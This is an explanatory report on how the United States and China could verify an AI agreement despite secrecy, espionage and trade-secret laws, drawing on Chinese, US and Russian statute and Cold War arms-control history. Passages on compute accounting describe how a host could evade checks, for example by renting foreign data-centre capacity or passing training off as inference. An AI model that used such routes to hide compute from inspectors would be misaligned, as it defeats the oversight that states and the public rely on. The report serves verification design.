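# AI verification that states with strict secrecy laws could accept

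## What must AI verification show, and what do states want to hide?

AI verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state or company is keeping an agreement about artificial intelligence. The term comes from arms control, where inspectors count missiles, seal equipment and compare what they find with a declaration, a formal statement of what a state holds or does. The United States and China have no such arrangement for AI. If they agreed to cap the size of the models they train, each would want proof that the other was complying, and would have to ask to see things that the other's state-secret, espionage and trade-secret laws protect. Arms controllers call the party under inspection the host and the party doing the checking the inspector, and in a deal between two rivals each state is both.

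*Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, defines verification as the ability to attest to claims about how others build and use AI, without compromising the security of the systems or anyone's proprietary information. Verification would be fairly easy if it didn't have to protect security and proprietary information.

### How developers train a model, and why inspectors would count chips

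A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights, with hundreds of billions of them or more. Developers set the weights in a computation called a training run. Software feeds the model a passage of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the software calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction. It makes those changes and repeats the process with more text for weeks or months. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, and the software reinforces whatever earned a high score. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference.

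Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. One such operation on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP. No single chip could finish in a reasonable time, so developers spread the work over thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, joined by fast cables because the chips must keep exchanging partial results. Anyone who knows four quantities can estimate the total:

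total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × running time

The H100, a chip that the American firm Nvidia introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and draw about 14 megawatts, including cooling. The leading laboratories now use clusters many times that size.

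Most proposals for verifying AI start with compute, or processing power. The UN board gives five reasons. First, frontier training requires compute, and the amount used has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. Second, large clusters are bulky, which makes them easier to detect than data or algorithms. Third, suppliers can withhold chips, unlike an algorithm that has already spread. Fourth, compute can be measured. Fifth, supply is concentrated, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

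An alternative is to check the model itself. The board is pessimistic about this because interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, cannot yet reliably show a model's inner workings to an outside party. A model is also hard to find, since a trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Compute is still only a rough proxy for what a model can do, which is what the drafters of a treaty would care about. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and a developer can train a model with less compute by using the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. So a limit written in FLOP gets weaker every year unless somebody keeps lowering it. A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction, which the board lists among the ways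 to get around any check that relies on tracing hardware.

### Hardware, use and content

A state would have to prove different things depending on what it promised. Its claims could be about its hardware (how many chips it has, and where), how it uses that hardware (for training or inference, and on what scale), or the content of a particular training run or model.

A cap on chips or a freeze on new data centres calls for a hardware claim. The evidence can come from manufacturers' shipping records, chip serial numbers and on-site counts by inspectors. A state's own satellites and sensors, known in treaty language as national technical means, can also detect large sites by their cooling plant and power supply. Showing that no undeclared site exists is much harder than checking declared ones, and visits to declared sites cannot show it.

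A host state may consider even its chip count sensitive. The UN board warns that facts as basic as location and compute capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information. An adversary could use a list of the data centres that serve an army or an intelligence agency to choose targets. A full Chinese inventory would also reveal how many chips China's own factories can make and how many foreign chips have got past American export controls, which the US government would like to know. An honest Chinese declaration would also let US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent check his own impressions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said he saw few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, and thought China's own chips were "probably many years behind".

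Verifying a cap on the size of training runs also requires a use claim, a claim about what the chips are computing. Some signs are visible from outside the machines. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and exchange a great deal of data, while chips that serve the public handle many separate requests, and their load rises and falls over the day. Logs of which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long, would be better evidence if the inspector could trust them. But training and inference have become harder to tell apart. When a model learns by attempting tasks, much of the computation is inference, because the model has to generate the attempts. A host could pass off a good deal of it as ordinary service to customers.

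Some of the secrets at stake belong to cloud companies and their customers. Job logs can show who a cloud company's customers are, how busy they are, and what the military runs on rented machines. Detailed traffic patterns may hint at a model's size and design, which would be useful to competitors.

Other promises are about content, for example that a developer left certain data about pathogens out of the training set, that a model passed agreed safety tests, or that the model now in service is the one the inspectors examined. The best evidence would be the complete record of the training run, including the data, code and weights, because an inspector could use it to repeat part of the computation and compare results. But sharing that record would give away the entire secret, since anyone who copied the weights would have the model, and the code and data would help them build the next one.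 Researchers have proposed ways to check a run without handing all this over, with uneven success.

Even a test result can be sensitive. Since April 2024, American nuclear laboratories have assessed Anthropic's AI models for nuclear and radiological risk in a Top Secret setting. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for judging the cyber abilities of frontier models. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the benchmark is classified because published thresholds could expose sensitive information about offensive and defensive cyber operations. On that reasoning, Washington could hardly tell a Chinese inspector which test an American model had passed, let alone show the answers.

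### Cheating and leaking

AI verification has to balance the risk that a party cheats undetected against the risk that a rival learns something useful from the inspection. Giving inspectors more access generally makes cheating harder but leaks more likely. A missed violation harms the inspector, while a leaked secret harms the host.

It makes sense for verification to be forgiving about chip counts and very strict about anything that touches the weights. If a state hid 1,000 H100s from the count, matching the run described above would take about 900 days, compared with 90 days on 10,000 chips, and by then the result would probably be well behind the frontier. A count that misses a few per cent of the chips may therefore be good enough, at least until better algorithms bring the forbidden model within reach of the hidden chips. But a single successful copy of the weights is a total loss, and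 no later inspection can undo it.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the tension between transparency and security explains much of military history. They ask why rivals hardly ever negotiate the outcome that their weapons would have produced, when doing so could in principle save the money they spend on arms.

In Coe and Vaynman's account, each side could gain by cheating on an arms deal, so neither will rely on one without monitoring. The monitoring has to reveal enough to expose a violation. But the same information (where the weapons are, how many, and how well protected) can help the other side attack the weapons or plan around them, which shifts the balance of power the deal rested on. A deal is possible only if some level of transparency is high enough to reassure the inspector and low enough to leave the host secure.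 Otherwise both sides go on arming, even if both would have kept their word. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great-power competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that those arms races make up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

On this account AI is a worse case than missiles in one respect, because an inspector who copies a file of weights has the model itself, while counting missiles does not give an inspector a missile. AI looks easier in another respect, because the largest data centres are too big to hide and their owners often advertise them, so confirming an address gives a rival little new information. Much also depends on the tools. An instrument that could report one agreed fact and nothing else could give the inspector more assurance for the same exposure, and a good part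 of the technical work on AI verification is an attempt to build such instruments.

The theory may not explain every refusal of arms control. States also refuse because they expect to win the arms race, and they can respectably say that inspection would expose their secrets. Outsiders find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China have not yet reached this problem in their talks on AI. Their officials first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to new talks in Beijing in May 2026 and outlined them when Xi visited Washington that September.

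The September agreement sets up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for incidents. The official texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese government wrote "AI". Stan (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026) pointed out that the White House text does not define an incident. Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) could not establish what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that nobody had said publicly who would staff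 the channel. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Expectations rose a little before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), written for the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Bessent described a firmer agreement, that no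 major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Neither government has explained how that will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

None of these published terms includes verification. The September wording on AI commits the two governments to exchanging views and opening a channel, but a government that received a warning through it would have to rely on the sender's honesty. The readout by 杨 and 王 mentions neither verification nor the military understanding. That understanding would be very hard to verify even with goodwill, because counting chips would not reveal whether an officer approved a strike, and the records that might reveal it are in command systems that a military would be very reluctant to open to a rival.

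The Asia Society, writing before the September summit, thought the more immediate obstacle might be bureaucratic, because authority in both capitals rests mostly with people who cannot test models. It expected a process of at least one to two years, leading to technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures, first on cyber and biological misuse, rather than a single arms-control treaty.

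## What do secrecy laws forbid, and what exceptions do they allow?

Even the narrow exchanges that the Asia Society expects would need someone in each government with the legal power to give information to a foreign government. Secrecy laws determine who has that power, and China, the United States and Russia all have lawful ways of giving secrets to foreigners. But the power to approve a disclosure is often split between several bodies, and an official who gets the procedure wrong risks punishment.

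To compare the three systems, suppose a treaty obliges each state to give the other a list of its AI chips by data centre, with the address, owner, chip model and number installed for each site. A cap on compute would probably require at least this much information.

### What China classifies

China's main secrecy law is the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which the legislature revised in February 2024. Article 2 defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, that the authorities have identified by legal procedure, and that is restricted to a limited group for a limited time. Sensitive information is therefore a state secret only if someone with the authority to classify it has done so.

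Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) lists the categories of state secrets: major policy decisions, defence, foreign affairs, economic and social development, science and technology, state security and criminal investigation, and anything else that the national secrecy administration determines. A chip list could fall under defence, the economy or science and technology, and the last category is open-ended. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) argues that the ambiguity gives the government discretion over enforcement. The foreign affairs category could help a treaty because it includes secrets that China has promised other countries to keep. An American declaration given to Beijing in confidence could therefore be a Chinese state secret, with Chinese penalties for leaking it.

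Catalogues list what is secret in each field. China's secrecy administration decides their contents, alone or with the ministry concerned, and the Central Military Commission does so for the armed forces. Central and provincial bodies can classify information at all three levels (top secret, secret and confidential), and city-level bodies at the lower two. An official who finds something that no catalogue covers must protect it before seeking a decision. Under Article 25 of the State Council's implementing regulations (2024), the agency proposes a level and refers the matter upwards within ten working days, and the secrecy administration then has ten more working days to decide.

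Since May 2025, the national rules on classification have required agencies to classify as little and as precisely as possible. If the consequences are serious, officials can face discipline for classifying information they shouldn't, as well as for failing to classify information they should.

The science ministry's 2015 secrecy provisions set a more specific test for technology. Agencies should classify a scientific matter if disclosing it could weaken national defence, reduce China's international competitiveness in science and technology, hold back long-term development, or harm the country's reputation and foreign relations. But they may not classify what is already public at home or abroad, or what they cannot realistically keep to a known group. An unpublished training method that puts a Chinese laboratory ahead could meet the competitiveness test, but the existence of a data centre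 that its owner advertises could not, at least by itself.

Article 36 requires agencies to guard against leaks from the "aggregation and association" of data, and to protect any combined data that amount to a state secret. For example, a table combining individually harmless facts about a thousand data centres would show how China distributes its computing power and which regions depend on a few sites. The table would not automatically be secret, since combined data must still fall within a secret category, but Article 36 gives a cautious official good reason to classify it even when every line is public.

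Article 20 allows a narrow exception. If an agency has kept information secret in the course of its own work and then decides that the work requires disclosure, officially publishing the information declassifies it. Beijing could use this exception to announce a national total. Article 20 would not cover a list that Beijing passed privately to Washington, because the list would not be published.

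### Giving a Chinese secret to a foreigner

The private route is in Article 37, which the 2024 revision changed in a way that matters for a treaty. The 2010 text required approval from the responsible department of the State Council or of a provincial government, and a confidentiality agreement with the foreign party. The 2024 text only requires agencies to act "in accordance with relevant state provisions".

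This leaves the government free to set up a special procedure for a treaty without amending the statute, but a foreign negotiator can no longer learn from the statute who has to sign off. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* suggested that the implementing rules might borrow the existing system for exporting data. Article 44 of the State Council regulations instead requires a review and assessment, a confidentiality agreement, and supervision of how the recipient keeps the secrets, but it still doesn't name an approving authority.

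Under the older 2015 science provisions, central departments approve the release of technology at the secret level, and either central or provincial departments can approve it at the confidential level. In principle, top-secret technology should not go abroad. An exception needs the consent of the responsible central department and then the approval of the national science administration.

Maps are the closest precedent for a list of sites. A Chinese catalogue of mapping secrets from 2020 includes aerial images of closed military zones that are accurate to ten metres or better, so precise coordinates could make an ordinary list secret. China's measures on giving classified survey data to foreigners allow it with approval from the Ministry of Natural Resources, or from a provincial office for a provincial project. The Chinese organisation applying must show that the type, quantity and accuracy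 of the data match the purpose. The ministry consults the military and can require technical treatment of the data, such as blurring the coordinates. It refuses if unclassified data would be enough.

Those measures would need changes before they suited arms control. Officials have 20 working days to decide and can take ten more, but the time they spend consulting the military does not count, so the military could delay a declaration indefinitely. The applicant also has to recover the data within six months of the end of the project, but inspectors need to keep old declarations so they can spot missing buildings by comparing this year's list with last year's.

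Needing a confidential document for work does not excuse skipping the required procedure. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported the case of an employee surnamed Gao who set off on an official trip abroad with a confidential document. Investigators accepted that Gao needed it for the trip, but Gao had no export permit and received a formal demerit.

Under Article 40, nobody may open a military zone or other closed secret site to outsiders without separate approval from the relevant department. The 2024 revision added military administrative zones, a less tightly guarded class of military land, and required the authorities to control the areas around sensitive sites. Visits to a commercial data centre next to a base could therefore be a problem even if the centre had no military customers.

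### Chinese data that nobody has classified

Leaving the list unclassified would not settle the matter, because several other laws cover information that is not a state secret.

Article 64 of China's secrecy law covers "work secrets", which are matters that an agency produces or obtains in its duties and whose leak would cause some harm, but not enough to make them state secrets. Central bodies draw up their own lists of work secrets. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the concept mainly binds government staff. That is reassuring for companies but less so for a treaty, because government staff would compile the treaty's list.

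China's Counter-Espionage Law used to protect state secrets and intelligence. Since its 2023 revision, it has also covered "other documents, data, materials, or items of concern to national security", according to the English version of Lexis China's *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), even if nobody has classified them. The law forbids providing these things illegally, so a disclosure that Chinese law authorises should be safe. But an engineer who answered an inspector's unexpected question on a subject outside the agreed list would not have that protection.

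Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 also bars companies and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. Serious breaches carry fines of up to five million yuan. An arms control inspectorate may not count as a law enforcement body, but a company's lawyers would probably assume that it does until told otherwise. The same article requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under China's treaties, which gives treaties a legal role that they lack under the secrecy law. Companies also need a government security assessment before they export what the law calls important data.

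The last category is trade secrets. According to *Provisions for the Protection of Trade Secrets* (Mok, 2026), the new rules of the State Administration for Market Regulation, in force since 1 June 2026, extend protection to data and algorithms, which an inspector would want to see when checking a training run. But the owner of a trade secret can choose to share it, which nobody can do with a state secret. The rules require businesses to obtain, disclose and license trade secrets on the basis of free will and good faith. *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (China IPR, 2026) points out that many commentators have wrongly called the rules "regulations". They are the rules of a single agency and rank below a statute, so a law that implemented a treaty could override them.

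### What the United States keeps back

American law has two main kinds of official secret. Presidents define the first by executive order. Under the order that Barack Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A private company's chip inventory therefore starts out unclassified. But the order, like China's Article 36, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new.

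The second kind is Restricted Data, which Congress defined in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and its use to produce energy. Lawyers call it "born secret" because no official has to classify it. The number of chips at a weapons laboratory would not normally be Restricted Data, but a simulation of a warhead running on them would be, and so might an AI model's answer about weapon design. Since 1994 the act has included an exception that lets the President authorise the release of Restricted Data to another nation, under a formal agreement for cooperation, where this is necessary to verify a treaty.

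Congress has been stricter with foreign inspectors on American soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of suspected sites, called challenge inspections, which the host has no right to refuse. But under 22 U.S.C. § 6727, the President may deny any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the United States. The same 1998 law forbids inspectors to send samples to a laboratory outside the country, although the convention provides for analysis abroad. An equivalent rule for AI might stop inspectors from taking a copy of a job log or a suspect chip out of the country.

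US law also protects private owners. If the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant from a judge, based on probable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. A foreign government's suspicion may not meet that standard if it rests on satellite pictures that the foreign government is reluctant to share. A company can also sue the United States for compensation if an inspector leaks its proprietary information. Once the company makes a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. Being able to recover losses may give a laboratory less reason to lobby against the treaty, although money would be poor compensation for stolen model weights.

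The broadest restriction is the national security exclusion, a right to keep certain sites out of inspection. It comes from U.S. agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Under section 8161 of the U.S. Code, no current or former site of the Defense or Energy Departments that has "direct national security significance" may be declared or inspected under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widened the agency's access. Officials also may not give the IAEA Restricted Data or classified information. At least 60 days before sending a declaration, the President must give Congress the list of sites and certify that every agency with a security interest has examined each one.

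The Department of Defense (DoD) applies the exclusion broadly. Instruction 2060.03 (DoD, 2019) extends it to sites the department leases as well as those it owns, and to other facilities whose proximity or connection to a defence site could give inspectors access to that site. If officials lack the information to decide, they exclude the facility until they have it. They can also withdraw a facility that is already under IAEA safeguards when circumstances change. Under the instruction, however, staff must first try managed access, an inspection in which the host may cover or limit what inspectors see.

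The exclusion matters little in its original setting, because the United States is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and the IAEA is not there to check whether it is making weapons. Congress ruled out "setting a good example of cooperation" as a reason for the President to approve environmental sampling. An AI treaty would be different, because it might be meant to limit military computing. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won places on a Pentagon cloud contract in 2022. If an AI treaty copied the DoD wording, which covers leased spaces and facilities connected to defence sites, the exclusion might put some of the country's largest commercial data centres off limits to inspectors. China could claim the same exclusion for any site that served its army.

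### Russia's treaty clause

Russia's 1993 Law on State Secrets also covers military, economic, scientific and foreign policy information, and the President approves the detailed list of what is secret. Unlike the Chinese law, it makes an international obligation to exchange information openly, such as a treaty commitment, a ground for declassifying that information (Article 13).

Article 18 covers transfers of information to another state or an international organisation when the information remains secret. The federal government decides, after an interdepartmental commission on secrecy has given its expert opinion that the transfer is possible. An agreement with the recipient must set out how it will protect the information. A foreign negotiator can therefore learn from the statute whose approval to ask for, though this does not make Russian officials any more willing to give it.

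### Who could release the chip list

The list would need different permission for different lines.

| Part of the list | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's commercial site | The company, if the figure is neither classified nor restricted as important data | The company | The company, if the figure is not on the state list |
| The combined national list | The compiling ministry, after a secrecy review and an agreement with the recipient | The President, probably after notice to Congress | The federal government, on the commission's opinion |
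| Military sites | The military authorities, under the Central Military Commission's rules | Nobody, if Congress copied the nuclear exclusion | The federal government, on the commission's opinion |

No Chinese ministry could release the whole list alone, because the military sets its own secrecy rules. A single objecting agency could also delay the release. Under Article 26 of the State Council regulations, agencies that dispute a classification must treat the information at the highest proposed level until the dispute is resolved.

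A Chinese implementing law would therefore have to name one body with the final say over civilian and military entries, and give it a deadline. It would have to approve the yearly transfer in advance, as a standing case under Article 37, and let the American side keep old lists. It should also state that a company reporting its chips for the treaty is not providing data illegally under the Counter-Espionage Law and has the approval that the Data Security Law requires. The drafting would be simpler if the two sides wanted the national total to be public. The law could require its publication, and Article 5 of the regulations forbids agencies to classify anything that the law requires them to publish.

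Congress would first have to make companies report their chips, because the federal government can't hand over information it doesn't have. The law would also have to give federal employees authority to disclose companies' confidential business information, since doing so without legal authority is a crime. It would need a warrant procedure fast enough to meet the treaty's deadlines. The hard part would be the exclusion for military sites. A treaty could let each side keep these sites off the list and still require one total for the chips in them. But if Congress copied the American nuclear statute, the law would bar disclosing even that total, because the statute forbids giving inspectors information of direct national security significance about any defence site.

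Russia could probably allow the data exchange by passing a ratification law that specifies the data and then changing the President's list. Its constitution puts treaties above ordinary statutes.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Proposals for AI verification commonly include interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. A large secret training run needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might know something that a power meter can't show. But secrecy law damages this part of verification most, because the evidence has to come from a person who can go to prison for giving it.

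In China, staff with access to state secrets need permission to go abroad, which the authorities must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security. Staff who leave their jobs face limits on travel and new employment during a cooling-off period, and must keep the secrets even after it ends. Anyone who discovers a leak must report it promptly, and State Council regulations provide rewards for this and protect citizens who report breaches of secrecy. Under the criminal law, illegally giving state secrets to a foreign organisation carries five to ten years in prison, and life in serious cases.

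Russia has gone further. Since 2022 it has been a crime for a Russian citizen to cooperate confidentially with a foreign state or international organisation against the country's security, even if no secret is disclosed. The sentence is up to eight years, and a private conversation with an inspector might be enough to break the law. However, the 1993 law forbids officials to classify facts about violations of the law by state bodies. If the treaty were part of Russian law, evidence of a breach could in theory never be secret, though few engineers would risk prison by relying on that argument.

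American protections are stronger but limited to domestic reporting. An intelligence employee can take a complaint to an inspector general or to Congress. A company's employee has immunity under trade-secret law for confidentially reporting a suspected crime to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official. Neither rule protects somebody who tells a Chinese inspector about an undeclared cluster. If the information were a trade secret, prosecutors could charge that person with economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The penalties for disclosing defence secrets are heavier.

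Official interviews avoid some of this because the host has agreed to them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may interview staff at a site, but only with the host's representatives present, and the host may object to questions it considers irrelevant. Such interviews are enough to clear up an honest discrepancy in the records, but they are much less likely to produce a confession when a security officer is present.

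Secrecy laws also affect how much an inspector can conclude from the absence of whistleblowers. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is hiding a training run. If a hidden run would have a 50% chance of producing a whistleblower within a year, a year without one should lower the inspector's estimate to about 11%. If the chance is only 5%, because informants face life in prison, the estimate should fall only to about 19%. These numbers are invented, but the same treaty clause would expose a state that tolerates whistleblowers much more than one that imprisons them.

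The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who campaigned for nuclear disarmament, proposed in the 1990s that treaties should require states to give their citizens the legal right and duty to report violations to an international authority. It would be hard to get any of these three governments to agree to that for AI. They might accept a narrower immunity that covers only answers to agreed questions, such as whether a building holds undeclared chips. Even then, the immunity would depend on the host country's courts honouring it after the inspectors had left.

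## How did secretive states come to exchange weapons data?

The Soviet Union guarded its military data at least as closely as any government that might now sign an AI treaty. When it began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the United States in November 1969, it published no figures for its nuclear missiles and gave none to the American negotiators. In 1991 it agreed to tell the United States every six months how many long-range missiles it had, of which types and at which bases. This change took more than twenty years and several treaties, the first of which required very little data from Moscow.

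### Watching from outside

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement, often called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles for five years. Counting launchers was practical because satellites can photograph a silo, a deep concrete-lined hole, while crews are still digging it, whereas a missile can be hidden in a shed.

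Under both agreements, each side would check compliance using its own "national technical means of verification", and agreed not to interfere with the other side's or deliberately conceal things from them. These were mostly photographic satellites, along with radars and listening posts that tracked missile tests. Because the phrase was vague, both governments could protect these systems without admitting to any of them. The United States did not publicly acknowledge its photographic satellites until 1978.

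The ban on concealment did not oblige either side to change its existing construction practices. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep the roof, but if a state started covering its silos, the other side could ask it to explain. In the 1970s the Soviet side complained about the large shelters that American crews put over Minuteman missile silos during building work, and the Americans eventually made them smaller. Complaints like this went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met in private.

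Observation from above suited a secretive state because nobody had to hand over a document, so no official had to ask permission to release a secret. Moscow agreed not to hide certain large objects from overhead view, most of which it would have struggled to hide anyway.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examined 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that all ten clauses against interference and all seven bans on concealment were in bilateral treaties. An American-Chinese agreement on AI with such clauses would fit that pattern, but a worldwide one would have no precedent among those treaties.

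Watching from outside was much less useful when the two sides disagreed about what the rules covered. The Interim Agreement gave no figure for Soviet land-based missiles, so the Americans worked from their own estimate of about 1,600 launchers. The agreement restricted "heavy" missiles, but the Soviet delegation refused to define the term. Washington published its own definition, which did not bind Moscow. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the SS-11 it replaced. American analysts could measure it quite well, but without an agreed definition they could not show that it broke the rules.

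### American names for Soviet missiles

In the early talks, both delegations discussed Soviet weapons using American names, such as "SS-9", "SS-11" and "SS-19", and American figures, which the Soviet side did not have to confirm.

Secrecy also applied within the Soviet delegation. *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (Allison, 1974) describes a session at which the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, could not remember which missile was larger, the American Minuteman or the far bigger Soviet SS-9. Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, corrected him, then asked an American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues".

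General Yuriy Lebedev, a Soviet military adviser at the talks, thought this picture was unfair. In WGBH's American television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he said that the delegation knew enough about Soviet arms, that the officers naturally knew more of the details, and that American delegates also called in experts when a question was beyond their knowledge. But at a later conference on the Carter and Brezhnev years, a former Soviet official said that his country's Foreign Ministry knew about nuclear war only "from American sources", according to a transcript held by the National Security Archive. Allison's story and this remark suggest that the diplomats were short of information, even if Lebedev is right that the delegation as a whole was not.

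Starting with borrowed figures was sensible because it let the talks go ahead before Moscow had decided to disclose anything and let Soviet civilians discuss their own country's weapons. But a treaty that required reductions needed a starting number that both sides accepted.

### The agreed data of 1979

SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna in June 1979, limited missiles carrying several warheads that could hit separate targets (MIRVs). Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, so the negotiators agreed on rules that made counting them unnecessary. If either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. Similarly, all launchers of a type developed and tested for intercontinental missiles counted as launchers for such missiles, according to the treaty text reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an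 American non-profit. In Ukraine, where silos for single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles stood close together and looked much alike, the Soviet side agreed to count them all as silos for multiple-warhead missiles.

The two governments also signed a memorandum with figures for ten categories of weapon. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces the numbers, which describe the forces on 1 November 1978. The three that made up the main total were:

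| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |

The treaty would have capped each total at 2,400 and then, from 1981, at 2,250. By agreeing to 2,504, the Soviet Union accepted that it would have to give up 254 launchers or bombers. The United States would have had to give up 34. Because the two sides had agreed on the totals, they could no longer argue about how many launchers existed, as they could have after SALT I, but only about whether each had removed its surplus.

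On the day of signing, each side also gave the other a statement of its current forces. The Soviet count of launchers with MIRVs had risen in less than eight months, from 576 to 608 on land and from 128 to 144 on submarines. The parties planned to update the data at regular meetings of the Standing Consultative Commission.

American intelligence already had a good idea of these totals, but Moscow had not declared them before. In his history of the talks, the journalist Strobe Talbott reports Semenov remarking that this had repealed four hundred years of Russian history. The disclosure was still limited, leaving out locations, spare missiles and the number of warheads on any particular missile. The treaty also called the SS-19 the RS-18, which was not the name the Soviet armed forces used.

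The US Senate never approved SALT II, though both sides said that they would respect its limits for a time.

### From totals to individual missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of land-based missiles. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union listed its missiles site by site and let American inspectors visit. Some American analysts thought that Moscow had understated its stock of SS-20s, the main Soviet missile that the treaty banned. Analysts could use satellites to count the SS-20s at bases fairly well, but not those in storage, so the declaration gave the United States information that it could not easily get on its own.

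*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the two countries tried inspections on these missiles before applying them to long-range ones, where more was at stake. It also finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, extended this approach to long-range forces. According to the Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness*, a Russian account, each side sent the other the numbers, technical data and locations of its weapons every six months. The exchanges included site layouts and photographs. Between updates, the two sides sent short formal notifications of events such as the movement or destruction of a missile. START I had 152 types of notification.

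The Soviet security services were involved throughout. In *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, Nazarkin (2021), who headed the Soviet delegation, recalls that his instructions came from a group that included the Defence Ministry, the arms industry and the KGB, and that getting the group to agree was as hard as negotiating with the Americans. Oleg Baklanov, the Communist Party's secretary for defence, wanted to end the talks. When *The Washington Post* published an article that dwelt on Soviet concessions, apparently based on well-informed sources, Baklanov cited it as proof that the treaty served only the United States. Gorbachev overruled him. A Chinese leader who wanted to disclose data about chips might also need the rank and the will to overrule opponents.

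The hardest data problem concerned missiles on trucks. The Soviet Union had built them because an attacker could not be sure where they were, so declaring all their positions would have defeated their purpose. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the American side accepted that it made no sense to verify these missiles in a way that unduly compromised their ability to survive an attack. That is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. START I gave each small group of mobile launchers a declared home area of no more than five square kilometres, but let them disperse far more widely. Seven times a year, either side could ask the other to open the shelter roofs at chosen bases and display the launchers, so that satellites could count them. The Americans could therefore learn how many launchers there were without being able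 to follow them in a crisis.

The United States also had secrets to protect. Moscow wanted binding limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, but the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that a given ship had nuclear weapons aboard, and foreign inspectors on its ships would have ended that policy. According to Nazarkin, the two sides settled for yearly notifications outside the treaty, with a ceiling of 880 missiles each.

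### Missile telemetry

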